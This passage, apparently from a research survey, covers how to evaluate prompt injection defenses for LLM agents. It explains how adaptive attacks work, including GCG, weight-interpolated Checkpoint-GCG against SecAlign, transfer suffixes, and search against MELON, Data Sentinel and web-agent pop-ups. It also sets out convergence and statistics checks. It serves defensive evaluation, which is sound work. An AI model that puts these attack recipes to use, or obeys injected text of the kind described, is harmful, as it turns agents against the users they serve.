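A random search also needs attempts that differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the difference has to come from either random changes to the text or randomness in the target. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, sending it 1,000 times amounts to one attempt. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by N, the number of attempts. This ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in its main experiments, so almost every attempt produced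 a new response.

It also gives a cheap way to report effort. If k of M stored attempts succeeded, and an attacker tries them in random order, the first success comes on average at attempt number

(M + 1) / (k + 1)

With 4 successes among 100 attempts, that is about attempt 20. An evaluator can calculate this from attempts they have already made.

Random search is also a warning about convergence. Hughes and colleagues found that success follows an approximate power law,

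−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

and that a curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate after 10,000 to within about 4.4 percentage points for text. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% and 78%, give b ≈ 0.28. With that value, going from 5,000 to 10,000 attempts adds only about 4 points. An evaluator might reasonably call the attack nearly converged at that stage. But if the law continued to hold, ten more doublings would take success to about 96%.

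*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the power law is exact. Other researchers had reported that success eventually rises faster than a power law predicts, which the paper attributes to the limited size of the test sets. This explanation is plausible because even the hardest request in a small set has some fixed chance of success, and once attackers try often enough to break it, few failures remain. Extrapolating the curve far beyond the measured attempts therefore risks overestimating or underestimating success, but under both accounts, small gains from doubling the number of attempts can add up.

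### When the more relevant search does worse

The Gemini report by Shi and colleagues contains the clearest failure of an effort check on prompt injection defenses, which they identified themselves. They used three automated attacks. In TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), one model writes injections and another discards the weak ones and suggests improvements. Actor-Critic also uses a writer and a critic, but guides them with the probability that the target model will make the harmful tool call. Beam Search adds random tokens to the end of an injection and keeps those that raise that probability.

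They tested eight defenses on one task, in which an attacker uses a calendar entry to try to get the user's passport number out of Gemini 2.0. They ran each search twice, once against the undefended model and once against the defended one, and measured success against the defended model both times. The table shows the best of the three attacks.

| Defense | Search without the defense | Search against the defense |
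|---|---|---|
| Examples of attacks in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Rewriting the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning after the retrieved text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Asking the model to check itself | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that sees the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier that sees only the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

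An attacker who can search against the defended model can also use an injection prepared elsewhere, so the right-hand column should never be lower, but it is much lower for two defenses. Counting each attack separately, the search against the defense did worse in 8 of 24 cases.

The largest reversal involves a classifier, separate from the agent, that reads the retrieved text and the agent's response and decides whether an attack took place. Actor-Critic injections prepared without this defense got past it 68.2% of the time. When the same attack searched against the defense, its best success rate was 5.0% after about 115,000 queries, although the search without the defense had needed only half as many. Shi and colleagues scored every injection on 500 held-out conversations, so chance can't explain the difference. An evaluator who ran only the adaptive attacks would have reported a 14.8% attack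 success rate, which makes the defense look quite strong.

They suspect that, much as with obfuscated gradients in image defenses, the defended model gives the search a noisy or jumpy signal even though working injections still exist. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacks transferred from another model for this reason.

Their appendix on scoring supports this suspicion. Actor-Critic's score compares the average token probability of the harmful tool call with that of a refusal. But a call can have a high average and still be unlikely if its first few tokens, which determine whether the agent uses the tool, are improbable. The score also penalizes differences in spacing or quotation marks that don't matter. They tried several variations of the score, but none made the search noticeably more efficient. In the random rewording experiment, too, the probability of the harmful call had little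 connection with how often the attack worked.

The choice of attack matters as much as the effort spent on it. Against the undefended model, TAP succeeded 12.4% of the time and Beam Search 86.4% when the target was a password reset token in a structured email. With a structured calendar entry, TAP succeeded 99.6% of the time and Beam Search 10.0%. Neither attack is generally stronger, so an evaluator who ran only one would sometimes report strong resistance in a model that had no defense.

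### Why a flat curve is not convergence

The doubling check is simple for images. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting attack success against the number of iterations until the curve flattens. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 on common image datasets, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries, and in unusual cases even gradient attacks have needed a million iterations.

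The curves for text do flatten. Nasr and colleagues report that their search mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, well short of its limit of 800. Even with all 800 queries, it broke only 20 of the 29 scenarios (69%) that people had broken in the human contest. An evaluator who doubled the limit from 200 to 400 would see little change and might wrongly conclude that the search had found everything.

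Participants had an advantage because up to about 500 people tried each scenario independently, while the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer. The search was therefore roughly as good as a dedicated individual, but it lacked the different starting ideas of a large group.

Each run of the evolutionary search builds on its own earlier attempts, so the attacks it generates become more alike. Further queries then mostly produce variations on attacks that have already failed. Restarting the search can avoid this, but Nasr and colleagues never did so.

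How much restarts would help depends on why the search failed, which we can't determine from the flat curve. If every scenario had the same 69% chance of being broken in a single run, two independent runs would break 90% of them and three would break 97%. But if the nine unbroken scenarios needed a kind of injection that this mutator never produces, restarts would add nothing.

The reinforcement learning attack on Data Sentinel shows that a search can also look converged before it succeeds. At first the attacker proposed simple injections that the defense immediately rejected, so the attack's scores stayed low. Partway through training it found a few that partly worked, refined them quickly, and ended with an injection that exploited the details of the defense. Anyone who had checked for convergence early on would have seen a flat line and stopped. Scores rose more smoothly against the other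 defenses, so this pattern may be most common where a defense rejects almost everything in the same way.

Scores can also rise without the attack getting better. In the tests against StruQ, the attacker could choose the phrase that the model was supposed to repeat. The attacker learned to write the phrase many times, because models tend to continue a repeated string. This raised the score without testing the defense, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

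The doubling check has the same weakness on images. If a defense has flattened the gradient, an attack that follows the gradient makes no progress, so doubling the steps changes nothing and the attack seems to have converged. The image checklist therefore also includes random starting points, gradient-free attacks and attacks transferred from other models. Evaluators of prompt injection defenses need similar backups.

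### What a convergence test would need

A sound test would run several independent searches for each scenario and count the scenario as broken if any of them succeeds. The evaluator would then double the queries per run and the number of runs separately. The search has converged only if neither change breaks new scenarios. Carlini and colleagues report that at least 10 random starting points work well for images. Nobody has established a comparable number for text, and it may be higher given the variance between runs.

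The runs should start from different texts. *AgentXploit* reports a drop after changing the starting texts, which suggests that ten runs from one template would tend to fail in the same ways. Using different methods also helps, as the reversal between TAP and Beam Search shows, and so does including injections prepared against the undefended model.

Two independent searches also give a rough estimate of how many breakable scenarios both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Suppose each search breaks 50 scenarios, including 40 that both break. Together they have found 60, and the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 40, or about 62. The true total is probably higher, since scenarios that are hard for one search tend to be hard for the other.

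Scenarios that people have already broken test the search more directly, because the evaluator knows that a working injection exists and can attribute any failure to the search. The search missed 9 of the 29 contest scenarios (31%), and with so few scenarios the real miss rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 50%. A search that misses this often can show that a defense is weak, but its failure to find an injection is little evidence that the defense is strong. An evaluator who improves the search should see the miss rate fall on these scenarios before trusting a result of no successful attacks elsewhere.

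Finally, evaluators should run each successful injection again. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful jailbreak prompts a second time, the prompts worked only about 20% of the time, because the search had stopped at the first lucky answer. An injection that succeeds once in 800 queries is still a weakness, but an attacker who gets one chance against the live target needs one that works reliably. Shi and colleagues score the chosen injection on conversations not used in the search, which gives a lower and more useful success rate than the one measured during the search.

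## Should white-box attacks beat black-box attacks?

An attacker who has a model's weights can ignore them and only send queries, so evaluators of image defenses expect white-box attacks to do at least as well as black-box ones. Carlini and colleagues expect gradient-free attacks to succeed on very few images where gradient attacks fail. If there are more, they advise looking for what those images have in common and why the white-box attack failed on them.

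When a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, the usual explanation is that the defense has masked its gradients. This explanation assumes that something must have interfered if gradient search loses, because gradient search is normally the strongest attack on images. On language models, attacks that use gradients or output probabilities often lose to text-only attacks, sometimes even when the model has no defense. A black-box win still shows that the white-box search missed working injections, but it is weak evidence that the defense caused the failure.

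### Greedy coordinate gradient search

The standard white-box attack on language models is greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG. Its inventors designed it for jailbreaks in 2023, and other researchers have adapted it to prompt injection. The attacker writes an instruction into the data, such as "Print exactly 'Hacked'!", and adds a suffix of 20 tokens, which at the start are usually 20 exclamation marks. They choose the reply y that they want, here "Hacked", and look for the suffix s that makes it most likely. The loss to reduce is

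L(s) = − Σⱼ log P( yⱼ | prompt, s, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁ )

where yⱼ is the j-th token of the reply. Each step of the search has three parts:

1. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the current suffix and uses it to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss at each position.
2. They draw 512 candidates from these replacements, each differing from the current suffix in one token.
3. They run the model on all 512 and keep the candidate with the lowest loss.

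The search stops when the model gives the reply the attacker wants or after 500 steps. A search that uses all 500 steps therefore runs the model 500 × 512 = 256,000 times to produce one short suffix. Nasr and colleagues allowed their text-based search at most 800 queries per scenario.

The attacker uses the gradient only to choose which token changes to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20 positions, there are about 2 million ways to change one token, and the attacker tests about one in 4,000 of them. The gradient works well for images because each pixel changes only a little per step, but a text attacker has to swap a whole token, and the gradient at the old token may be unrelated to the loss at the new one.

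*May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets et al., 2025) compares GCG with the same kind of search without gradient guidance and finds almost identical average loss curves. If that holds generally, GCG is close to a random search that keeps the best candidate of each batch, which needs output probabilities but not weights. The comparison is part of an explanation of why GCG fails against one defense, SecAlign, so gradients may help more elsewhere.

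### Mixed results

Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend searching in the text itself. They ran GCG against only one of their 12 defenses, RPO, which adds an optimized passage to the prompt to stop a model from answering harmful requests. GCG succeeded 96% of the time, and their reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time. On a few hundred test prompts, a two-point gap could easily be chance, and both rates are too close to 100% to tell which search is stronger. GCG's result does show that gradient search can work. But RPO defends against jailbreaks, not prompt injection, and the reinforcement learning attack used more than the model's replies, since its score included the probability the model assigned to the target text.

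The gap is wider for some prompt injection defenses. Pandya and colleagues reported that GCG succeeded against StruQ about 60% of the time, while Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attack succeeded in every case they tried. In its original evaluation, Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks, including those from GCG, but the reinforcement learning attack got past it every time. The papers used different setups, so the exact differences mean little, but in both cases an evaluator who had run only GCG would have greatly overestimated the defense.

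The ranking of attacks also changes with the underlying model. *SecAlign* (2024) tested its own defense and found that GCG was the strongest attack on models the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. AdvPrompter, which trains another language model to write the suffixes, did better on models that companies had already tuned to follow instructions. The ranking of Shi and colleagues' TAP and Beam Search changed even between tasks on the same model.

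Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight defenses they tested in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with success rates consistently above 50%. This is strong evidence that none of the eight is reliable, but weaker evidence about how much protection each one gives. At a success rate just above 50%, many attacks still fail, either because the agent resisted or because the search may have missed a working injection.

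### Better white-box attacks on SecAlign

The measured success rate of a white-box attack can depend heavily on how the search is run, as results for SecAlign show. SecAlign trains a model on pairs of replies to prefer the one that answers the user over the one that obeys an instruction in the data. In the SecAlign paper, GCG almost never succeeded. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reran GCG on the released StruQ and SecAlign models, got very different results from the original papers, and reduced both defenses' effectiveness further with adaptive attacks.

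Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, trained their own copies of SecAlign. GCG with 500 steps succeeded on 6% of 50 prompts against a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters. They suspected that the search was starting from a poor suffix. Fine-tuning changes a model gradually, and developers can save copies along the way, called checkpoints. Yang and colleagues attacked an early checkpoint, which is easy to attack, then used the successful suffix as the starting point for the next checkpoint, and so on up to the finished model.

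Checkpoint-GCG succeeded up to 96% of the time against SecAlign. Giving ordinary GCG the same total number of steps made little difference. The problem was its starting point, so an evaluator who doubled the steps as a convergence check would have seen a flat curve and accepted a success rate near zero.

Real attackers don't usually have a developer's checkpoints. Yang and colleagues therefore mixed the undefended weights with the defended ones,

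θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ_undefended + t · θ_defended

and used 51 mixtures, from t = 0 to t = 1, in place of the checkpoints. The attack succeeded on 90% of 20 prompts, after an average of 1,205 steps. With so few prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%, but even the lower figure is far above 6%. Anyone can run this attack if the developer has published both sets of weights.

Pandya and colleagues changed the goal of the search. In a language model, a mechanism called attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Their attack, ASTRA, looks for tokens that direct the model's attention to the injected instruction and away from the rest of its input. A large model has thousands of attention units, called heads, so ASTRA uses gradients to find the heads where a small change in attention most affects the probability of the reply the attacker wants. It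 succeeded 75% of the time against SecAlign on a Mistral model and 57% on Llama-3.

| White-box attack on SecAlign with Llama-3 | Reported by | What it uses | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, 500 steps | Yang and colleagues | Defended weights | 6% |
| ASTRA | Pandya and colleagues | Defended weights, including attention | 57% |
| GCG through 51 mixtures | Yang and colleagues | Defended and undefended weights | 90% |

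The rows are not fully comparable. ASTRA could place up to 25 tokens before or after the instruction, whereas the standard test allows a suffix of 20. Pandya and colleagues found that both GCG and ASTRA generally succeeded more often as the limit rose from 20 to 35 tokens, so part of ASTRA's advantage probably comes from the extra length. All of these tests also use short instructions, such as to print a word, which is much simpler than making an agent choose a tool and fill in its arguments.

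They also give the attacker the exact prompt, including the user's request. Pandya and colleagues say this assumption is often unrealistic. Yang and colleagues relaxed it by optimizing one suffix on 10 prompts and testing it on 198 others. Checkpoint-GCG's suffix worked on 75.3% of them, and ordinary GCG's worked on none. An attacker who knows the prompt can also use any suffix that works without knowing it, so evaluators can rank these two attackers too, with the one who knows the prompt at least as strong.

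### Transfer from a substitute model

Transfer attacks find inputs on a substitute model and then try them on the target, which avoids relying on the target's gradients, since these may be misleading. Carlini and colleagues advise choosing a substitute as similar to the target as possible, such as the same model without the defense, and ideally finding inputs that fool several substitutes at once.

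Yang and colleagues used their SecAlign-defended Llama-3 model as a substitute for the 8-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, which is built on a newer Llama model and uses a revised form of SecAlign's training. They sent the suffix from Checkpoint-GCG to the target unchanged, and it succeeded 63.9% of the time. Their white-box attack started from a suffix found by ordinary GCG and ran 5,000 more steps using the target's weights, but it succeeded 0% of the time.

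An image researcher would recognize this reversal and rightly distrust the white-box figure. The target's gradients were still useful when the search started from the transferred suffix. Five steps of GCG on the target's weights then achieved a 78.3% success rate on held-out prompts. The ordinary search had failed because it started too far from a working suffix.

A failed transfer is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Suffixes from Mistral and Qwen substitutes never worked on the MetaSecAlign target, although the Llama suffix did. Evaluators usually have a closer substitute, the undefended model from which the defended one was built. If the defense is a detector or another separate component, they can run the search with that component turned off. Shi and colleagues found that injections prepared this way sometimes worked better than those prepared against the complete defense.

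### Taking the best of all attacks

Evaluators can fix the check by counting a scenario as broken in the white-box setting if any attack they ran breaks it, since a white-box attacker can use gradient searches, text-based searches and transferred injections. By this rule, the white-box ASR against the 8-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign is at least 63.9%, even if the evaluator's gradient search never succeeded.

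The repaired result can never be lower than the black-box result, so it can't reveal a bad search. The evaluator still needs the separate results for that. Suppose gradient search breaks 30 of 100 scenarios and text search breaks 70, including 25 of the same ones. The white-box ASR is 75%, counting scenarios broken by either search. The 45 scenarios that only text search broke show that gradient search alone would have been a poor test. As with images, the evaluator can examine those scenarios to see what gradient search missed, without assuming that the defense is responsible.

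They can also start the gradient search from the best injection found by other means, and keep that injection if the search doesn't improve on it. Any increase then measures what access to the weights adds. For the transferred suffix, the increase was about 14 percentage points after five steps, although the before and after figures may not cover exactly the same prompts. A second way to measure this is to compare guided and unguided search with the same number of model runs, as Pandya and colleagues did.

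When a company offers its model only through an interface, an outside evaluator can't run these gradient tests. That would be a serious gap in an image evaluation, but it matters less for text because the strongest published attacks on most of these defenses didn't need gradients.

### Ranking attackers by what they know

Knowledge of the defense is a good way to rank attackers on text, while access to weights is a poor one. An attacker who knows the defense can ignore that knowledge, so their best attack must do at least as well as an unaware attacker's. The knowledge is also easy to use, because an evaluator can describe the defense to the language model that writes the injections. In Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attacks, the attacking model received the method section of each defense's paper.

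Carlini and colleagues see no justification for a threat model in which the attacker is unaware of the defense, and they call protection against such an attacker the bare minimum. Carlini and David Wagner once tested image defenses with unaware attackers to show that some failed even against a weak attacker, and they now regret not making that purpose explicit. The unaware attacker is still a useful baseline for this check. If the aware attacker does worse, as Narisetty and colleagues' did against Progent, the aware attack needs more work.

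### MELON with and without knowledge of the defense

MELON runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls. In the real run, the agent gets the user's request, and in the summary run, it is only asked to summarize the tool results. Suppose a user asks the agent to invite Dora to a Slack workspace, and a message from Dora tells it to invite a stranger as well. Summarizing doesn't require inviting anyone, so if the agent invites the stranger in the summary run too, the instruction must have come from the message, and MELON flags it.

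To get past MELON, an attacker needs text that makes the agent act in the real run but not in the summary run. Nasr and colleagues told their attacker nothing about MELON, and its search still reached a 76% ASR on Llama 3.3 70B. They attribute this to chance, since some injections happened to work only in the real run. That may not take much luck, because many of their successful injections present the attacker's task as something the agent must do before it can finish the user's request, and a model that is only summarizing has no such request to finish.

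When the attacker had MELON's paper and code, the search soon added the note that tells summarizing systems to ignore the instructions, and the attack success rate rose to 95%.

Without a defense, the search succeeded on Llama every time. MELON therefore appears to prevent 24% of attacks when the attacker is unaware of it and 5% when the attacker is aware. If both evaluations covered the same 80 scenarios, that is about 19 scenarios versus 4, a difference too large to be due to chance alone, even allowing for variation between runs. Most of MELON's apparent protection on this model came from the attacker not knowing about it.

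The 95% also appears in their main results, so the figures there for other models probably come from the aware attacker too. MELON lowered the search's success rate by 4 percentage points on GPT-5 Mini, 11 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12 on MetaSecAlign. These drops are a better estimate of MELON's value than the result with the unaware attacker, though a stronger search might shrink them further. The people in Nasr and colleagues' contest didn't know which defenses they might face, and the researchers recommend giving human attackers this information in future tests.

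### Which secrets a defender may keep

Cryptographers publish their algorithms but keep their keys secret. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a similar secret from a defense-aware attacker if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker who can query the system can't extract any information about it. Fresh randomness for each input is acceptable, but adding a fixed random vector to a classifier's output is not, because an attacker can find the vector by subtracting the output they expected from the output they got.

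MELON's summary request meets the first condition, since the defender can rewrite it in a minute. But rewriting it doesn't help much, because the attacker only needs to know that the other run asks for a summary, not the exact words. The request probably fails the second condition, because an attacker could send injections with different if-clauses ("if you are summarizing", "if you are translating") and see which ones get through.

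A defender could instead choose the replacement task at random from a long public list each time, which would be much closer to a legitimate secret. An attacker who knows the user's request might still get around this by telling the agent to act only if it is working on that request.

Data Sentinel's secret is the key that a separate detector model has to repeat before the data reaches the model doing the user's task. It is better protected than MELON's secret because the defender can choose a new key for every input and the detector's reply never has to leave the system. The key can therefore meet both conditions.

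Nasr and colleagues got past the defense without needing the key in the injection. Their printed example, which doesn't mention a key, tells the model that its main task is to classify text as spam or normal and that sentiment is only a secondary signal, although the user had asked for the sentiment. The detector evidently kept repeating the key anyway. The key stayed secret, but the defense wrongly assumed that any injection that misled the other model would also mislead the detector.

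But the search did use the key. Its score combined the probability the target model assigned to the wanted answer with the probability the detector assigned to the key, giving the second 1.5 times the weight. An outside attacker doesn't have the live key or the detector's probabilities. If they have a copy of the detector, they can choose their own key and compute the same score. Without a copy, they might learn only whether the system flagged their text, which would make the search much harder. Evaluators should therefore search with one key, test the final injection with others, and state whether the attacker had a copy of the detector.

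### How much feedback the attacker gets

Attackers can also be ranked by how much feedback they get. An attacker who sees a detector's score can ignore it and use only the verdict, so extra feedback can't make their best attack worse. In practice, researchers allow very different amounts of feedback. Against filters such as PIGuard, Nasr and colleagues' search received both the verdict and the detector's confidence score, whereas *AutoDojo*'s received only the number of successes. Nasr and colleagues' search did much better against PIGuard, but the models, tasks and numbers of queries also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the score helped.

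In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) varied the feedback according to the defense. They tested agents that use websites on a user's behalf. The attacker adds a pop-up with ordinary text, such as a notice that the session has expired. The pop-up's button downloads a file or leads to a page where the agent can sign in or grant a permission. The attack succeeds if the agent requests the file, types into the sign-in form or grants the permission before the defense intervenes.

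The unaware attacker uses a fixed pop-up. The aware attacker has a description of the defense's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not its weights. This attacker uses a language model that rewrites the pop-up's text and can change the page background, with up to 10 attempts on the defended agent for each page. The table shows the three defenses that made the most difference against the fixed pop-up. SnapGuard looks for suspicious features in screenshots, DeAction checks each proposed action against the user's request, and In-Context Defense adds examples of cautious reasoning to the agent's prompt.

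| Defense | Feedback to the aware attacker | Agent's input | Unaware | Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Detection report and measured values | Screenshot | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| SnapGuard | Detection report and measured values | Screenshot and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | The guard model's full response | Screenshot | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction | The guard model's full response | Screenshot and page elements | 70.4% | 74.1% |
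| In-Context Defense | The agent's responses and actions | Screenshot | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| In-Context Defense | The agent's responses and actions | Screenshot and page elements | 90.9% | 95.2% |

Without a defense, the fixed pop-up succeeded 92.0% of the time against the agent that sees only screenshots and 89.3% of the time against the other agent. The aware attacker did better than the unaware one in all 21 combinations of defense and agent that Zhang and colleagues tested. Their design makes the opposite result unlikely, because the fixed pop-up is the aware attacker's first attempt, and the search keeps it if it succeeds. They then ran each chosen page three more times, so that one lucky success during the search wouldn't count as a result.

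SnapGuard lost the most protection against the aware attacker. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the screenshot's visual complexity, and the attacker could see the measured values and change the background. Seeing the exact values probably helped. But SnapGuard had also stopped the most attacks to begin with, so the attacker had the most room to improve against it.

The aware attacker had more knowledge, more feedback and more attempts than the unaware one, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Nasr and colleagues' MELON comparison is cleaner because both attackers searched against the defended agent and differed only in their knowledge of it. For the web agents, an evaluator could keep the description of the defense and the 10 attempts the same, and run the search first with only a success or failure signal, then with the verdict, and then with the full report. If the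 attacker did worse with the full report, the search would be using the extra information badly, which Shi and colleagues' results make a real possibility.

Zhang and colleagues also tested transfer between agents. They tried the pages that had worked against the original agent in at least two of three runs on two other models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. Average success rates ranged from 83.9% to 94.7% across models and agent types. An attacker who can't query the target agent can therefore develop an attack against a different one and then use it on the target. These rates are higher than an attacker could expect across all pages, because they include only pages that had already worked. The defense also stayed the same, so the results don't show whether a page prepared against one defense would get past another.

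## Reporting checks: baselines, repeated runs, utility and false alarms

Several items on the 2019 checklist concern how evaluators count and report results, not how strong their attacks are. These items depend little on the inputs being images, so they transfer to prompt injection with small changes. An evaluator who applies any of them carelessly can still reach wrong conclusions.

### Combining attacks scenario by scenario

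An evaluator who runs several attacks should report the percentage of scenarios that at least one of them breaks. Suppose that, out of 100 scenarios, attack A breaks scenarios 1 to 40 and attack B breaks scenarios 41 to 70. The best single attack has a 40% success rate, but an attacker who can use both breaks 70 scenarios, so the reported rate should be 70%. Carlini and colleagues ask for this figure on images, and *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* applies the same rule to text.

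*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that the combined attack success rate rises with the number of attempts even if the attacks get no better. An author who runs ten attacks on a rival's defense and three on their own will therefore tend to make the rival's defense look worse.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) avoids this when it compares attacks aimed at one kind of target with attacks aimed at others. For every case, it draws the same number of attacks from each group, then counts the cases each group breaks. It then resamples the cases 10,000 times to see how much the difference depends on which cases were in the test.

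Results for each task are worth publishing too. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), an adaptive attacker made up to 64 attempts per task on each of seven web-browsing agents. Against the most resistant agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5, the attacker succeeded on about 314 of the 1,024 tasks (31%). It succeeded on 284 of those tasks against the other six agents as well. About nine in ten of the Sonnet 5 agent's failures were therefore shared by every other agent, and a defender would want to look at those first.

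### Choosing an injection and then testing it again

Some image defenses add randomness to the classifier. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to repeat each step of the attack over several random draws and average the results, so that the final image also works on a new draw. They also warn that a huge number of possible draws may not make the attack much harder, because an image that works on a moderate number of them often works on the rest.

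Agents have more sources of randomness, including the model's sampling of words. Results can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove this sampling. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026), a study of trading systems built from several language models, ran 31 test conditions three times each. The attack success rates had a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points between runs, and the paper treats gaps of a few points as only indicative. Some defenses also add randomness, such as delimiters that change with every request.

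Evaluators should therefore choose an injection using one set of runs and measure its success on another. The second set should use new random delimiters, since an injection that copies a delimiter from the search would fail when the delimiter changes. If the attacker doesn't know the user's request, the second set should also use different user tasks, as Shi and colleagues did with their 500 held-out conversations.

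In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) followed most of this procedure. They attacked Jev, a model that picks an action from a fixed list and reports a probability for each, instead of writing text. The attacker could rewrite the injected text up to 24 times, using the probabilities as feedback. Wu and Lim then ran the best text five more times and counted the case as broken if the model chose the attacker's action at least three times. By this measure, rewriting raised the attack success rate across the 510 cases from 1.8% to 3.5%.

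They also tested the best text found after 8 and 16 rewrites. One case passed the three-out-of-five test at one of these earlier stages but failed it at the end. An evaluator who had stopped at the first success would have counted it.

The attack success rate also depends on how many repeated runs must succeed for a case to count. After 24 rewrites, the attack succeeded in at least three of five runs on 18 cases, a rate of 3.5%, and in one or two runs on another four. Counting any success would raise the rate to 4.3%. The three-of-five threshold suits an attacker who has one chance against the live target, while counting any success suits one who can keep resending the text.

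Fresh runs also allow a better estimate of what repeated attempts would achieve. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) uses a formula for the chance that an agent passes k trials in a row, given that it passed c of n trials:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from c. An evaluator can count a trial as passed when the agent resists the injection. If an agent resisted 9 of 10 runs, the estimated chance of resisting five in a row is 126/252, or 50%, because half of the possible sets of five runs include the one failure. Subtracting this estimate from 1 for each scenario and averaging the results gives the attacker's estimated success rate within five attempts. Unlike the simple k-attempt formula, this method doesn't assume that every scenario is equally hard.

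If the attack involves a search, the evaluator should repeat the search as well. *Divide and Inject* (2026) ran two adaptive attacks three times each on four models, using the same 81 task and attack-goal pairs each time. Success rates had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.8 points for one attack and 1.9 to 5.8 for the other. The first attack still had the higher average on all four models, so the repeated searches supported the comparison.

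*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) also reports stable results after running 60 cases three times, with 27 of 30 categories changing by at most one successful attack. The category counts are weaker evidence of stability than the overall success rate because, with an average of two cases per category, one more successful attack can raise a category's success rate from 0% to 50%.

### What a zero can show

If an attack fails in 80 independent trials, its true success rate could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate p at which 80 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

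(1 − p)⁸⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3.7%

Some papers use a two-sided interval, which gives a slightly higher upper limit than a one-sided interval. *Learning to Inject* reports an upper limit of 2.6% for a fixed template that failed on all 144 AgentDojo pairs. The same method would give about 4.6% for 80 trials with no successes.

The limit applies only to the attack that the evaluator ran. AgentDojo's fixed message failed against undefended GPT-5 Mini in all 80 of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, so 3.7% would have been a reasonable limit on that message's success rate, but their search succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios.

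How the 80 trials were divided among scenarios also matters. Eighty runs of one scenario give almost no evidence about other scenarios, and one run in each of 80 scenarios can't show how reliably the defense resists attacks in any one of them. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends reporting variation between repeated runs separately from variation between tasks.

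Trials are often not independent, because benchmarks reuse tasks across scenarios. Wu and Lim's 510 cases combine 30 attacker goals with 17 user situations, and 14 of the 18 cases broken at the end shared one goal, an emergency dispatch. Treating the cases as independent would give a 95% interval of about 2.2% to 5.5% around the 3.5% success rate. Wu and Lim resampled goals and situations instead and got an interval of 0% to 10%. AgentDojo also pairs a small set of user tasks with a small set of injection tasks, so intervals that treat its scenarios as independent are probably too narrow.

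Comparing two attacks on the same scenarios is easier. *Learning to Inject* uses McNemar's test, which ignores every scenario where both attacks succeeded or both failed. If the attacks were equally good, each remaining scenario would be equally likely to favor either one. If one attack succeeds on six scenarios where the other fails, and the reverse never happens, the two-sided p-value is 0.031. Evaluators can use the same test to compare a defended and an undefended agent.

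### Baselines and rates per submission

Running the attack without the defense is a positive control for the attack and gives the baseline for judging the defense. The success rates with and without the defense have to use the same definition of success.

For each defense in their human contest, Nasr and colleagues turned one AgentDojo scenario into two challenges, one with the defense and one without. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The tables for five defenses contain 30 such comparisons, and a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defense in 17 of them.

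PromptGuard is a detector, so an injection that gets past it reaches the same model it would have reached without the detector. An attacker should therefore do at least as well when PromptGuard is absent. A large reversal like this one suggests a measurement problem, much as it would for image attacks.

The problem is that the number of submissions depends on participants' behavior. People may give up, repeatedly submit the same text, or keep going after they succeed, which this contest encouraged by rewarding short injections.

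Suppose 100 people attack an undefended agent, and each fails nine times, succeeds once and stops. The success rate is 100 out of 1,000 submissions, or 10%. With a defense, 80 people give up after five failures each. The other 20 each fail ten times, find an injection that works, and send 15 successful versions while shortening it. That makes 300 successes out of 900 submissions, or 33%. The defense stopped 80 of the 100 people, but the success rate per submission more than tripled.

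This example is invented, and Nasr and colleagues don't explain the reversals. They warn that an average over all participants can mislead, since many are inexperienced or submit spam. When they compare people with their automated search, they count a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make the general argument with an example from medicine. A higher two-year survival rate on a new treatment than three-year survival rate on the old one doesn't show that the new treatment is better. A larger sample or a confidence interval wouldn't help, because the two rates measure different things. The researchers ask evaluators to check that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing and that each reported rate measures its quantity accurately.

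A contest could meet these conditions by randomly assigning people to the defended or undefended agent, giving everyone the same number of submissions, and reporting the share of people who succeed. Organizers who have already collected submissions could pool the injections from both challenges and run each one several times on both agents.

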